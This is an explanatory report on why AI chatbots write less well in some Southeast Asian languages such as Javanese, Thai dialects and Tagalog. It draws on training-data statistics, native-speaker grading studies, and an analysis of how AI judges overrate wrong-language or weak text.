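# Why AI chatbots work less well in some languages, with evidence from Southeast Asia

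## What does it mean for a chatbot to be worse in one language than in another?

A chatbot is a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn to predict what comes next in a text by training on very large collections of writing. Much of that writing is in English. A chatbot that writes polished English can still produce broken sentences when asked for Javanese, drift into Indonesian, or give an answer that is Javanese only in its words.

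A chatbot can be worse in one language than in another in several ways, and researchers do not all measure the same ones. Southeast Asia is a good place to study these differences because, among its languages with tens of millions of speakers, some have at least a hundred times as much text online as others.

### How a chat model is made

Building a chat model starts with a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into the units a model reads and writes. These units, called tokens, are often words or parts of words. The tokeniser turns each token into a number because models can only process numbers. Developers usually choose the possible tokens by finding frequent character sequences in a sample of text, so text in a language that is rare in the sample tends to be split into more, smaller tokens.

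The next stage, pretraining, uses by far the most text and computing power. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After billions or trillions of these corrections, the result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. The model learns grammar and facts, such as Javanese word order or the name of a Javanese dish, only so far as they help it predict text. Each token normally counts the same, so a language that supplies one token in a thousand supplies one thousandth of the corrections. What the model learns from Indonesian may still help its Javanese, an effect researchers call cross-lingual transfer.

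Instruction tuning, also called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example requests with good answers, and often on people's preferences between answers. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes one case, the Vietnamese model PhoGPT, in a survey of Southeast Asian models it finished in December 2024. The company VinAI pretrained a base model of 3.7 billion parameters on 102 billion tokens of Vietnamese, then tuned it on instructions with responses and on nearly 300,000 conversations, and released the result as a chat version. Few developers in the region do both steps, because pretraining from scratch costs too much. Most take an existing model that learned mainly from English and train it further on local data.

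For that they generally need an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama models are the best-known example. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini or Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, is available only through its owner's service. Even when a model's weights are open, its training data may not be. Meta says the text used to train Llama came from publicly available sources, but the Carnegie Endowment points out that the training dataset itself is not readily accessible. Outsiders therefore cannot count how much Javanese went into most models, open or closed, and have to estimate it from public collections of web text. The owner of a closed model can also change or withdraw it, and then nobody can rerun a published test on the same system.

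### Four languages

Indonesian, Javanese, Thai and Tagalog are useful to compare because they differ in script, language family and, above all, the amount of text available for training. The last column of the table shows how much text each language has in *FineWeb2* (2025), a public collection of filtered web text that covers 1,868 language-script combinations and excludes English.

| Language | Speakers (approximate) | Script | Family and relatives | Text in *FineWeb2* |
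|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 43 million at home (2011); over 200 million in all | Latin | Austronesian; a standardised form of Malay | 349 GB |
| Javanese | 68 million | Latin; also a Javanese script and an Arabic-based one | Austronesian; related to Indonesian, but a separate language | under 2.4 GB |
| Thai | over 60 million, with second-language speakers | Thai | Kra-Dai; close to Lao | 279 GB |
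| Tagalog | 30 million native; many more as Filipino, the national standard | Latin | Austronesian; related to Cebuano and other Philippine languages | 8 GB (as Filipino) |

These figures are easy to misread. *Language Data Visualization*, a chart by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, compares the number of speakers of each language with the amount of text available. EleutherAI warns that the chart's sources mix counts of native speakers with counts of everyone who speaks a language. For Indonesian, the second count is about five times the first. File sizes are misleading too, because a Thai letter takes three bytes to store and an unaccented Latin letter takes one. *FineWeb2* has 60 billion words of Indonesian and 25 billion of Thai, a wider gap than the file sizes suggest. EleutherAI estimates that the matching English collection has about 11.5 trillion words, some 190 times the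 Indonesian total.

Tagalog is the hardest to place. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates that 0.76% of all web pages are in Tagalog, slightly more than the 0.67% in Thai, whereas *FineWeb2* holds 34 times as many gigabytes of Thai as of Filipino. OBDILCI's figures cover pages across the whole web, while *FineWeb2* contains the text left after downloading, language identification and filtering, which is closer to what a model learns from. Even estimates of English's share differ. OBDILCI puts it at 20% of pages, while the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) gives English nearly half of the world's web addresses.

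Javanese has little online text for its number of speakers. More people in Indonesia speak Javanese at home than Indonesian, yet it is not among the 80 largest languages in *FineWeb2*. Welsh, with fewer than a million speakers, and Latin, with no native speakers, are both on that list. *One Country, 700+ Languages* (2022) found more than 3 gigabytes of Wikipedia articles in Italian, which has a similar number of speakers to Javanese, but less than 50 megabytes in Javanese. Most other Indonesian local languages have even less. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025) lists Javanese as one of only a few with more than 10 megabytes of Wikipedia text, an amount the paper still calls tiny.

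According to W3Techs' *Top-site scores for content languages* (2026), Javanese is 1,612 times as common among the thousand most visited websites as among websites in general. Presumably a few very large sites offer a Javanese version and hardly any others do. People who speak Javanese at home do most of their schooling and official writing in Indonesian, which leaves less Javanese text for web crawlers to collect. Researchers call such a language low-resource, meaning that little digital text is available for training, however many people speak it.

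Javanese is an extreme case of a general mismatch between a language's number of speakers and its digital resources. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) compared the number of speakers of each language with the number of language models available for it, both on logarithmic scales. The slope was 0.312, so a language with ten times as many speakers has, on average, only about twice as many models. Speaker numbers accounted for 30% of the variation. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. The analysis counts models rather than text and leaves out languages that have no model. Other languages have a large presence online but a weak community of speakers. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025), which mapped 7,613 languages on these two measures, calls such languages "digital echoes". A small group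 of clergy, scholars or enthusiasts can produce a great deal of text in a language while its everyday speakers dwindle.

### What can be wrong with an answer

When a model answers in the language of the request, its answer is fluent if it is grammatical and well formed. It is natural if it is phrased as a native speaker would phrase it, which may not be true of grammatical text. It is coherent if each part of the text or dialogue follows from what came before, and factually correct if its statements are true. It is culturally relevant if it includes references, customs and forms of address that are correct for the speakers' community.

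An answer can meet some of these standards and fail others. In an invented example, a woman in Manila asks a chatbot, in Tagalog, for a text message inviting her grandmother to lunch on Rizal Day, the Philippine holiday for the national hero José Rizal. The chatbot offers *Lola, pumunta ka sa bahay namin sa ika-30 ng Disyembre para sa tanghalian*, or "Grandma, come to our house on 30 December for lunch." The message is fluent and coherent, its grammar is sound, and it does what she asked. It is also factually correct, since Rizal Day falls on 30 December. But it fails on cultural relevance because it addresses the grandmother as *ka*, the "you" for friends and children, and omits *po*, a word that marks respect. A granddaughter would normally write *kayo* and *po*. The message is not very natural either, since the phrasing follows the English and the date is spelled out as if in an official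 letter. If it gave the date as 12 June, which is Independence Day, it would be just as fluent but factually wrong.

A Tagalog speaker would notice the missing *po* at once, but a developer in California who checked the message by translating it back into English would not. The problem is harder in Javanese, because its speech levels change much of the vocabulary depending on who is being addressed.

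*SEADialogues* (Al Kautsar, Candra and colleagues, 2025) scores most of these qualities. It used four models from 2024 to write 32,000 dialogues in eight Southeast Asian languages, and it reports native speakers' grades for four of those languages, with three graders hired for each. Fluency, coherence and naturalness are graded from 1 to 3, and cultural relevance from 0 to 3. The category names don't fully describe what is measured. The top grade for fluency goes to dialogue that is "fluent, natural, and easy to read", so stiff but grammatical text can lose marks on fluency as well as on naturalness. On cultural relevance, 0 means that a dialogue has no cultural content, while 1 means that its content is inaccurate, stereotyped or irrelevant to the culture, so a low average could reflect either problem. The measure called "correctness" records only whether both of the requested topics came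 up. No one checked facts, although the paper's conclusion refers to factual correctness.

Grading coherence and fluency separately does show some differences that an overall score would hide. Aya Expanse, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, scored 2.84 for coherence in Javanese but 1.09 for fluency. This is odd because the lowest fluency grade describes text that is hard to understand, and it is unclear how graders could follow such a dialogue well enough to find it coherent. Perhaps the model was writing partly in Indonesian, which people who grew up with Javanese read easily.

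Naturalness is the most subjective of these qualities. For *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), people inspected samples of web text for training, and one annotator of Czech marked 34% of the texts as unnatural while another marked 1%. The category was broad and included keyword lists and boilerplate as well as obvious machine translation, but such a large disagreement is a reason for caution when comparing averages from different graders.

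### Worse than what?

A claim that a chatbot is worse in Javanese needs a comparison behind it, and people often run three different ones together.

One option is to keep the model fixed and change the language, which is the comparison that matters to a speaker who wants to know whether an assistant serves her as well as it serves others. In the *SEADialogues* grades, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.83 for fluency in Indonesian and 1.04 in Javanese, which is almost the lowest score possible. Each language had different graders, so a lower score could reflect stricter grading. This hardly matters for Llama, because the same Javanese graders gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 2.72 and so were evidently willing to give high marks. But Gemini scored only 2.30 in Thai, even though *FineWeb2* has over a hundred times as much Thai as Javanese. The grades alone can't show whether Gemini wrote worse Thai or the Thai graders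 were stricter, though stricter grading would fit the fact that all four models scored below 2.5 in Thai on both fluency and coherence.

Someone choosing an assistant for Javanese users will want to compare different models in Javanese. The same pool of people can then grade every model, so it doesn't matter whether Thai and Javanese graders differ in strictness. This makes a ranking of models in one language more reliable than a ranking of languages for one model. But it doesn't show how much worse even the best model is in Javanese than in English, which Al Kautsar and colleagues did not test. It also doesn't explain why one model does better than another. Their open-weight models both have 8 billion parameters, but OpenAI and Google have not published the size of the closed ones, so a lead for the closed models could come from size, training data or tuning.

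In the remaining comparison, researchers ask one model the same question in English and in the local language. Of the three comparisons, this is the best for finding the cause of a failure. Suppose the question is about a Thai tax rule. If the model answers correctly in English but wrongly in Thai, it contains the fact but fails to produce it in Thai. If it is wrong in both, it lacks the fact, and better Thai would not help. If it is right only in Thai, it probably learned the rule from Thai sources and cannot retrieve it in English. The Carnegie Endowment ran a small experiment of this kind, giving the same prompts in English, Malay and Thai to ChatGPT and to SeaLLM, a regional model from Alibaba. The method's main weakness is that it depends on translation. A question translated from English may sound odd in Thai, or may be one that no Thai user would ask, and in either case the score partly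 reflects the translator's work.

Even a well-translated question tests two skills at once, because the model has to understand the Thai and then write some. A model can be much better at one than the other. In an early test that the Carnegie Endowment reports, researchers gave ChatGPT thirty sentences to translate. It got 28 right from Indonesian into English and 19 in the other direction. With Sundanese, which is spoken on the island of Java, it got 9 right into English and none from English. The sample is small and that version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but the asymmetry suggests a simple addition to the bilingual test, which is to ask the question in the local language and request the answer in English. A model that passes this but fails when it has to reply in Sundanese has understood the question and has trouble writing the answer.

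## How do native speakers rate chat models in Southeast Asian languages?

Grades from native speakers are the most direct evidence of how well a model writes a language, but they are expensive to collect. In *SEADialogues*, Al Kautsar and colleagues collected them for Indonesian, Javanese, Thai and Minangkabau, a close relative of Indonesian from West Sumatra. They gave the models instructions in English and asked for text in the local language, so the study tests how well the models write a language but barely tests how well they understand it. Writing is probably harder than understanding, judging by the old Sundanese translation test.

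### Making and grading the dialogues

In each dialogue, a model writes both sides of a conversation between two invented people. The researchers started from 100 everyday topics, such as childhood television and local myths, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini write three scenarios for each. They replaced anything tied to one culture with a blank and revised the weak scenarios by hand. They prepared 300 descriptions of the speakers in the same way and kept 210. Then they filled the blanks from lists compiled for each language. In Indonesian, for example, "a family trip to" a blank became a trip to the rice paddies of Ubud in Bali. To prevent mismatches, they used a table of permitted pairs, which allowed Jakarta only with Indonesia and the Thai new year festival of Songkran only with suitable dishes such as the papaya salad *som tam*.

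Each prompt combined two scenarios with two named speakers and a limit on the number of turns. The instructions were to write a polite conversation, only in the target language, in which the speakers address each other with honorifics and move smoothly from one topic to the other. The four models, Aya Expanse 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, each wrote 1,000 dialogues in each of eight languages. The dialogues average about 14 turns and roughly 300 words.

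The researchers supplied the festival and the food, so a model only had to use them correctly. Someone whose request doesn't include such details would probably get less local content than these dialogues contain. The researchers' lists also contain errors. One list includes *bánh chưng*, a Vietnamese rice cake for the new year, as a ceremony, so an odd cultural reference isn't always the model's mistake.

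The researchers found their graders through their own contacts. The graders were all local people fluent in the language, and they read the prompt and then the whole dialogue before scoring it. They scored fluency, coherence, naturalness, cultural relevance and how engaging the dialogue was, and recorded whether both topics came up and whether the speakers matched their descriptions. The guidelines illustrated the score levels with examples in English, Indonesian, Minangkabau and Thai, but not in Javanese. There was no separate score for honorifics, although the prompt required them. If a young Javanese man speaks to an elder in the wrong speech level, the dialogue could lose marks for fluency, naturalness or cultural relevance, or lose none, depending on the grader.

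Al Kautsar and colleagues do not state how many of the 32,000 dialogues people graded, but the Thai graders may have graded 400, or 100 per model. Three AI judges agreed with them 85.5%, 79% and 86.25% of the time on whether both topics came up, and 400 is the smallest number of dialogues that could produce all three percentages. The figures for Javanese and Minangkabau also fit 400. If so, judging by the published spread of scores, chance could explain a difference of about 0.15 between two models' fluency scores in one language, and about 0.3 for cultural relevance, on which individual grades varied more.

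### The graders' scores

| Quality | Model | Indonesian | Javanese | Minangkabau | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency (1 to 3) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.92 | 2.72 | 2.32 | 2.30 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 2.88 | 2.73 | 1.46 | 2.15 |
| | Aya Expanse 8B | 2.75 | 1.09 | 1.48 | 1.70 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.83 | 1.04 | 1.50 | 1.98 |
| Cultural relevance (0 to 3) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.30 | 2.22 | 2.17 | 1.59 |
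| | GPT-4o mini | 2.11 | 2.23 | 2.16 | 1.42 |
| | Aya Expanse 8B | 2.02 | 1.93 | 2.15 | 0.71 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.95 | 0.36 | 1.88 | 1.37 |

In Indonesian, the models scored similarly on grammar, with two small models that anyone can download coming within 0.2 of the closed ones. Naturalness scores varied more. Gemini scored 2.60, Aya 2.49, GPT-4o mini 2.28 and Llama 2.09, so one open model, Aya, outscored a closed one, GPT-4o mini. Cultural relevance scores were lower than one might expect given how much local material the prompts contained. All four models scored close to 2, which describes a dialogue with some cultural relevance but noticeable inaccuracies or little depth.

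In Javanese, the two closed models scored above 2.7 for fluency, while the two open-weight models, Llama and Aya, scored near the minimum of 1. Llama and Aya failed in different ways. Only a quarter of Llama's Javanese dialogues covered both topics, and they averaged 1.17 for coherence. Graders can't easily recognize cultural details in incoherent text, so Llama's 0.36 for cultural relevance is weak evidence of what it knows about Java. Aya covered both topics in 97% of its dialogues, and graders found its Javanese dialogues the most engaging of the four models', at 2.75, despite their very low fluency scores.

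Aya's scores may reflect a drift into Indonesian. Researchers call an answer wholly or partly in a language other than the one requested a wrong-language response. Al Kautsar and colleagues did not count such answers separately, and their fluency rubric covers grammar, spelling and sentence structure but does not mention the choice of language. A grader might give a score of 1 to both broken Javanese and good Indonesian, although these are very different failures for a user.

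In Minangkabau, Gemini was the only closed model that beat the open-weight models on fluency. It was the only model to score above 2, while GPT-4o mini scored 1.46, no better than Aya or Llama. In Thai, both closed models led, but Aya came last on both fluency and cultural relevance, although it had beaten Llama on cultural relevance in the other three languages. Aya also covered both topics in only 65% of its Thai dialogues. The open-weight models therefore do badly in particular languages, presumably depending on what their developers trained them on, and a good score in one language is a poor guide to the score in another.

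Each language had different graders, so the table's scores are safer to compare within a language than across languages. The study has no English dialogues and none written by people. Human-written Thai dialogues would show how high the Thai graders score a real conversation. If they would give one 2.6, then Gemini's 2.30 is respectable. Al Kautsar and colleagues also don't report how closely the three graders for each language agreed.

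### Stories in Javanese and Sundanese

Pranida, Genadi and Koto (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages*, studied whether language models could help build a story comprehension test in Javanese and Sundanese. They included human writing and had people check the quality of what the models wrote. Each item has a four-sentence story opening, one ending that fits and one that does not. The stories cover twelve areas of local life, including food, weddings, farming and traditional games.

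All six models date from 2024 or shortly before. The prompt named the language and the topic, asked for cultural values in the story, and included five example stories in Javanese or Sundanese. Two native speakers per language then rated 50 items from each model. They graded fluency and coherence from 0 to 5, and answered yes or no on whether the two endings worked as intended and whether the story was culturally relevant. An item counted as a yes only if both raters said yes. The researchers also had native speakers write stories from scratch and correct Google Translate's Javanese and Sundanese translations of Indonesian stories.

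| Source of the stories | Fluency (0 to 5): Javanese / Sundanese | Endings work: Javanese / Sundanese | Culturally relevant: Javanese / Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 5.0 / 5.0 | 100% / 100% | 66% / 96% |
| Corrected machine translation | 5.0 / 5.0 | 100% / 100% | 18% / 14% |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 / 4.2 | 96% / 80% | 68% / 96% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.3 / 4.4 | 92% / 86% | 74% / 92% |
| Command R+ | 4.1 / 3.0 | 70% / 28% | 52% / 46% |
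| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.3 / 3.4 | 54% / 56% | 44% / 70% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.6 / 3.1 | 76% / 42% | 54% / 78% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.1 / 1.5 | 0% / 0% | 6% / 4% |

In Javanese, GPT-4o scored within half a point of the human writers on fluency. The human writers' perfect 5.0 may be inflated, though. Pranida and colleagues recruited two experts per language to write the stories and check each other's work, and do not make clear whether the same two people also rated the stories.

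In the last column, Claude's Javanese stories score higher for cultural relevance than those by Javanese writers, probably because the raters often disagreed about what counts as relevant. Their agreement in Javanese was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Since a story needed two yeses to count, disagreement lowers every figure, including the one for human writing. The Sundanese figures are more reliable, with agreement of 0.49, and there GPT-4o and Claude match human writers or come close. However, the test was fairly easy, because the researchers supplied the topic and the examples, and the raters judged only whether a story contained relevant norms or symbols, not how deep they went. When Pranida and colleagues looked at forms of address, they found hardly anything beyond *Pak* and *Bu*, roughly "Mr" and "Mrs", which are just as common in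 Indonesian.

The corrected translations are the clearest example in these studies of text that is fluent but not culturally relevant. Native speakers had fixed the grammar and swapped in local names and foods. Raters gave the stories full marks for fluency but found fewer than one in five culturally relevant.

Llama 3.1 appears in both this study and *SEADialogues*. In *SEADialogues*, the version with 8 billion parameters scored 1.04 out of 3 for Javanese fluency, while in this study the version with 70 billion scored 4.3 out of 5. Size may explain the difference, but the larger model also had an easier task. It was given five Javanese examples and had to write only a few short sentences, while the smaller one had to write some 300 words of dialogue. The larger model's score shows that an open-weight model from 2024 could write fluent Javanese sentences under favourable conditions, but barely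 half of its items had endings that worked. Its fluency score fell to 3.4 in Sundanese, while Claude's did not change. Mixtral failed in both languages. Loanwords made up 13% of its hundred most common words in Javanese and 16% in Sundanese, while GPT-4o and Claude had none among theirs.

### Regional varieties of Thai

In most tests, "Thai" means Central Thai, the standard variety. According to *Assessing Thai Dialect Performance in LLMs with Automatic Benchmarks and Human Evaluation* (Limkonchotiwat, Masuk and colleagues, 2025), Central Thai is the first language of only about 20 million of the 69 million speakers of Thai. The researchers tested models in three of the other varieties: Isan in the northeast, with 15.2 million speakers, Lanna in the north, with 6 million, and Dambro in the south, with 4.5 million. Native speakers translated 100 tasks, including the instructions, from Central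 Thai into each variety, and the prompts asked for answers in that variety. Twenty of the tasks were open requests for a local recipe or a conversation about local life. The rest were questions about a passage, summaries and translations.

For the open requests, three native speakers of each variety compared answers from two models without knowing which model had written which. They could prefer one, like both or reject both. They rejected both in 58 of 60 comparisons between Llama 3.1 8B and Typhoon 1.5 8B, which the Thai company SCB 10X developed for Thai. The 70-billion-parameter versions of these models did little better, and raters rejected both answers in 53 of 60 comparisons. Google's closed Gemini 2 won 55 of 60 comparisons with the larger Typhoon. Gemini 2 also won easily against GPT-4o in Lanna and Dambro, but in Isan the raters mostly liked both.

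Preferring one answer to another doesn't show how good it is, so two native speakers of each variety also scored answers to the other tasks. They gave each answer two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, one for the extent to which it was in the regional variety and one for how correct and natural its regional words were. Since the varieties have no standard spelling, the speakers accepted any spelling that gave the right pronunciation. The results below are converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

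| Variety | In the variety at all: Gemini 2 / Typhoon 1.5 70B | Correct and natural: Gemini 2 / Typhoon 1.5 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Isan | 86.6 / 10.3 | 82.4 / 15.7 |
| Lanna | 91.3 / 10.7 | 94.0 / 13.2 |
| Dambro | 75.5 / 30.5 | 68.5 / 30.0 |

Typhoon's answers were often correct, but in Central Thai. Any gains from its specialisation in Thai evidently did not extend to the regional varieties. Limkonchotiwat and colleagues also show that this is easy to miss without native speakers. On questions in Dambro, Typhoon beat Gemini by 52.1 to 47.9 on a standard automatic score, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. About nine-tenths of the words in those questions and answers are the same in Dambro and Central Thai, so a model can answer in Central Thai and lose few points.

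The samples are small, and the raters were volunteers aged 25 to 35. Nobody rated answers in Central Thai by the same method, so the study can't show how far human ratings fall when a user switches from the standard language to Isan. But the gap between the models is too wide for these limitations to matter much.

### Newer models

All the systems described so far are at least a generation old. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering the models on sale in 2026. It tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Indonesian, Vietnamese, Javanese, Minangkabau, Acehnese (from the northern tip of Sumatra) and Hitu (a small language of the Maluku Islands). Two annotators per language rated 810 short texts for fluency on a scale from 1 to 5, without seeing which model or prompt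 had produced them. Two-thirds of the texts came from prompts with extra help, such as example sentences or dictionary entries. The rest came from plain requests for a sentence or paragraph on a topic, which are closer to what a user would type.

Paragraphs that the three models wrote on a plain request averaged 4.76 in Indonesian, 4.72 in Vietnamese, 4.39 in Javanese, 3.42 in Minangkabau, 2.63 in Acehnese and 1.61 in Hitu. The order follows the amount of text available in each language. A score of 4 means grammatical text with slightly unnatural wording, so a typical Javanese paragraph was good but noticeably imperfect.

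Ratings differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. For fifteen-word sentences in Minangkabau, Gemini scored 4.87, GPT about 3.7 and Claude Haiku 2.08. In Acehnese, the scores were 4.65, 2.77 and about 1.1, so a person's view of how well chatbots write Acehnese would depend on which model they tried. When asked to write in Hitu, Claude replied in English that it did not know the language well enough. Raters had to give a 1 to any text in another language, so this honest reply got the same score as gibberish.

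The higher scores in the later study are not clear evidence of progress, because the two studies used different tasks, raters and scales. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 2.32 out of 3 for fluency in Minangkabau, and its successor scored close to full marks. But the earlier study asked for a whole conversation, while the later one asked for a sentence or a short paragraph, which leaves less room for mistakes. In Javanese, the two annotators also agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.37. Sinanta and colleagues report that dialect was one problem. Their dictionary mainly recorded the Javanese of Yogyakarta, and their annotator, who spoke the Arekan dialect of East Java, found some of its words unfamiliar. This problem arose in texts written with the dictionary's help, but a model that has learned mostly central Javanese could lose marks with an East Javanese reader for the same reason.

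All three models are among their makers' lower-priced models, so larger ones may do better. Sinanta and colleagues also considered two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, but dropped them because they were much less fluent in a trial, especially in the languages with little text. Both date from 2024, so the trial did not cover current open-weight models.

A little evidence on open-weight models comes from Cambodia. For *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026), one of the researchers, a native Khmer speaker, rated 240 answers without knowing which model had written them. The answers came from four leading closed models and two open-weight models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The open-weight models mostly ranked last or second to last. This fits the earlier results, but there was only one rater, and the open-weight models were again small.

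### The missing Tagalog ratings

No human rater graded a model's Tagalog in any of these studies. Al Kautsar and colleagues used only AI judges, language models that score other models' answers, for Tagalog, Vietnamese, Malay and Tamil. One of those judges gave Aya's Javanese a perfect 3.00 for fluency, while people gave it 1.09, so that judge's Tagalog scores are a poor substitute for a Filipino reader's.

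Two other projects involved Filipino speakers, but to check a test or an automated judge. For *FilBench* (2025), a set of tests in Philippine languages, three of the researchers, all native speakers, worked through 150 test items to see whether they would reach the official answers. They largely did, which is reassuring about the test but doesn't show how well any model writes. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 fairly recent models through simulated requests for help in ten East and Southeast Asian countries, using Tagalog for the Philippines and Thai for Thailand. GPT-5 mini scored the models, and the researchers recruited 42 people from the region to check its scores, with three people rating each of 1,250 dialogues. But in those dialogues the assistant had received hidden notes on the user's background, goals and taboos, which an ordinary chatbot would not have.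 The main comparison between the human ratings and GPT-5 mini's scores also pools all the languages.

A direct test would not be hard to arrange. *SEADialogues* already contains 4,000 Tagalog dialogues, 1,000 from each model, and three Filipino graders could score a sample with the existing rubric. That would show how well the 2024 models wrote Tagalog, though grading newer models would now be more useful.

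## Can AI judges and translated tests detect the gap?

Native speakers who can grade text are hard to recruit, so many studies use substitutes. Some have a language model score the answers, and others translate an English test and count how many questions a model gets right. Either method can miss the gap completely. On the three-point fluency scale, human graders gave Aya's dialogues 2.75 in Indonesian and 1.09 in Javanese. The main AI judge in the same study gave both 3.00.

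### How an AI judge scores a dialogue

Al Kautsar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as their main judge, with a method called G-Eval that gives the judge a prompt laid out like a form. The fluency form begins with the task, which is to rate a conversation between two people on one quality. The rubric follows, with the same three grade descriptions that the human graders had. The judge's next instructions are to read the whole dialogue, check each utterance for grammar, spelling and sentence structure, accept informal language if it is grammatical, and assign a score. The form ends with the name of the language, the dialogue, and the word "Fluency" beside a space for a number.

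G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the judge assigns to it, instead of just recording the number that the judge writes. If the judge put 80% of its probability on "3" and 20% on "2", the score would be 2.8. An average of exactly 3.00 over many dialogues therefore means that the judge assigned almost no probability to lower scores. G-Eval repeats the procedure with a new form for each quality, such as coherence or naturalness.

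The other two judges, M-Prometheus and R3, are open-weight models trained to evaluate text. They write a short explanation and then give a whole-number score.

Although the form for fluency names the language, none of its steps asks the judge to check that the dialogue is in it.

### The judge's scores beside the graders' scores

The table gives GPT-4.1 mini's average fluency score first and the human average second.

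| Model | Indonesian | Javanese | Minangkabau | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.00 / 2.92 | 3.00 / 2.72 | 2.99 / 2.32 | 3.00 / 2.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.00 / 2.88 | 3.00 / 2.73 | 3.00 / 1.46 | 2.99 / 2.15 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 3.00 / 2.75 | 3.00 / 1.09 | 3.00 / 1.48 | 1.56 / 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.00 / 2.83 | 1.60 / 1.04 | 2.43 / 1.50 | 2.71 / 1.98 |

The judge gave higher scores than the human graders in 15 of the 16 cases. In Thai it still ranked the four models in the same order as the graders, but in Minangkabau its scores didn't show Gemini's clear lead over the other three. The other two judges did little better. M-Prometheus gave both Aya's Javanese and GPT-4o mini's Minangkabau 3.00, while R3 gave them 2.85 and 2.83.

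GPT-4.1 mini scored the dialogues too high on language and culture, the two things local readers know best. For example, it gave Gemini's Thai dialogues 2.99 for cultural relevance, while Thai graders gave them 1.59. But when it rated how engaging the Javanese and Minangkabau dialogues were, it scored all four models lower than people did, sometimes slightly and sometimes considerably.

### Why did the judge miss the bad Javanese?

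Perhaps GPT-4.1 mini isn't good enough at these languages to detect the mistakes. That is plausible for Minangkabau, because GPT-4o mini, a slightly older model from the same company, scored only 1.46 when writing in it, but less plausible for Javanese, in which it scored 2.73. A model that can write Javanese about that well should be able to detect when a text is not Javanese.

The AI judge may have been able to tell Indonesian from Javanese but had no instruction to deduct points for the wrong language. If Aya drifted into good Indonesian, as its high coherence score suggests, the text would pass every check in the rubric. The human graders had the same rubric, but they may have assumed that text had to be in Javanese to count as fluent Javanese.

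Other automatic scores can also be high when an answer is in the wrong language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers that used AI judges, includes one by Raju and colleagues (2024) that describes judges that tended to prefer English answers even when the user had asked for another language. In *The Invisible Gap* (2026), a test of Indian languages written in Latin letters, an evaluator described one of GPT-5.5's Kannada answers as "almost English". According to the paper, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning would have given that answer a nearly perfect score.

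Mixed text is also common enough to matter. Sinanta and colleagues checked their models' texts against a dictionary of the requested language. For plain requests, 3% of the words in Indonesian texts were missing from the dictionary, compared with 25% in Javanese and 37% in Minangkabau. Some of these will be valid words, so the share of foreign words is probably lower.

It is also possible that the judge rewarded text for making sense. Its fluency scores for Javanese and Minangkabau look much more like the human scores for coherence than the human scores for fluency:

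| Model | Javanese: judge's fluency / people's coherence | Minangkabau: judge's fluency / people's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.00 / 2.90 | 2.99 / 2.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.00 / 2.92 | 3.00 / 2.75 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 3.00 / 2.84 | 3.00 / 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.60 / 1.17 | 2.43 / 2.41 |

The judge marked down Llama, the only model whose conversations people found hard to follow. This would happen if the judge accepted good Indonesian, but also if it could work out the meaning of bad Javanese, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

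Bias towards a related model is unlikely to explain GPT-4o mini's perfect scores. AI judges tend to overrate text from the same model, and OpenAI made both GPT-4o mini and the judge, GPT-4.1 mini. But the judge also gave Aya perfect scores, and judges from other developers scored GPT-4o mini nearly as high.

For Javanese, the best explanation seems to be that the judge accepted Indonesian, but this is an inference. The dialogues are public, so a Javanese speaker could test it by reading a few dozen of Aya's and marking each as Javanese, Indonesian or mixed. Researchers could also add a line about the requested language to the rubric and rerun the judge. If Aya's score fell sharply, that would mean the judge could already tell the two languages apart.

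### Why correlations can mislead

Researchers usually summarise a judge's reliability as a correlation with human scores. A correlation of 1 means that the judge's scores rise and fall exactly in step with people's, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Al Kautsar and colleagues report these Pearson correlations for fluency:

| Judge | Indonesian | Javanese | Minangkabau | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
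| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| M-Prometheus | undefined | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| R3 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.70 |

These figures are misleading if taken at face value. They make GPT-4.1 mini look useless in Indonesian, where its average scores were all within 0.25 of the human averages, and fairly good in Javanese, where its average score for Aya was almost two points too high.

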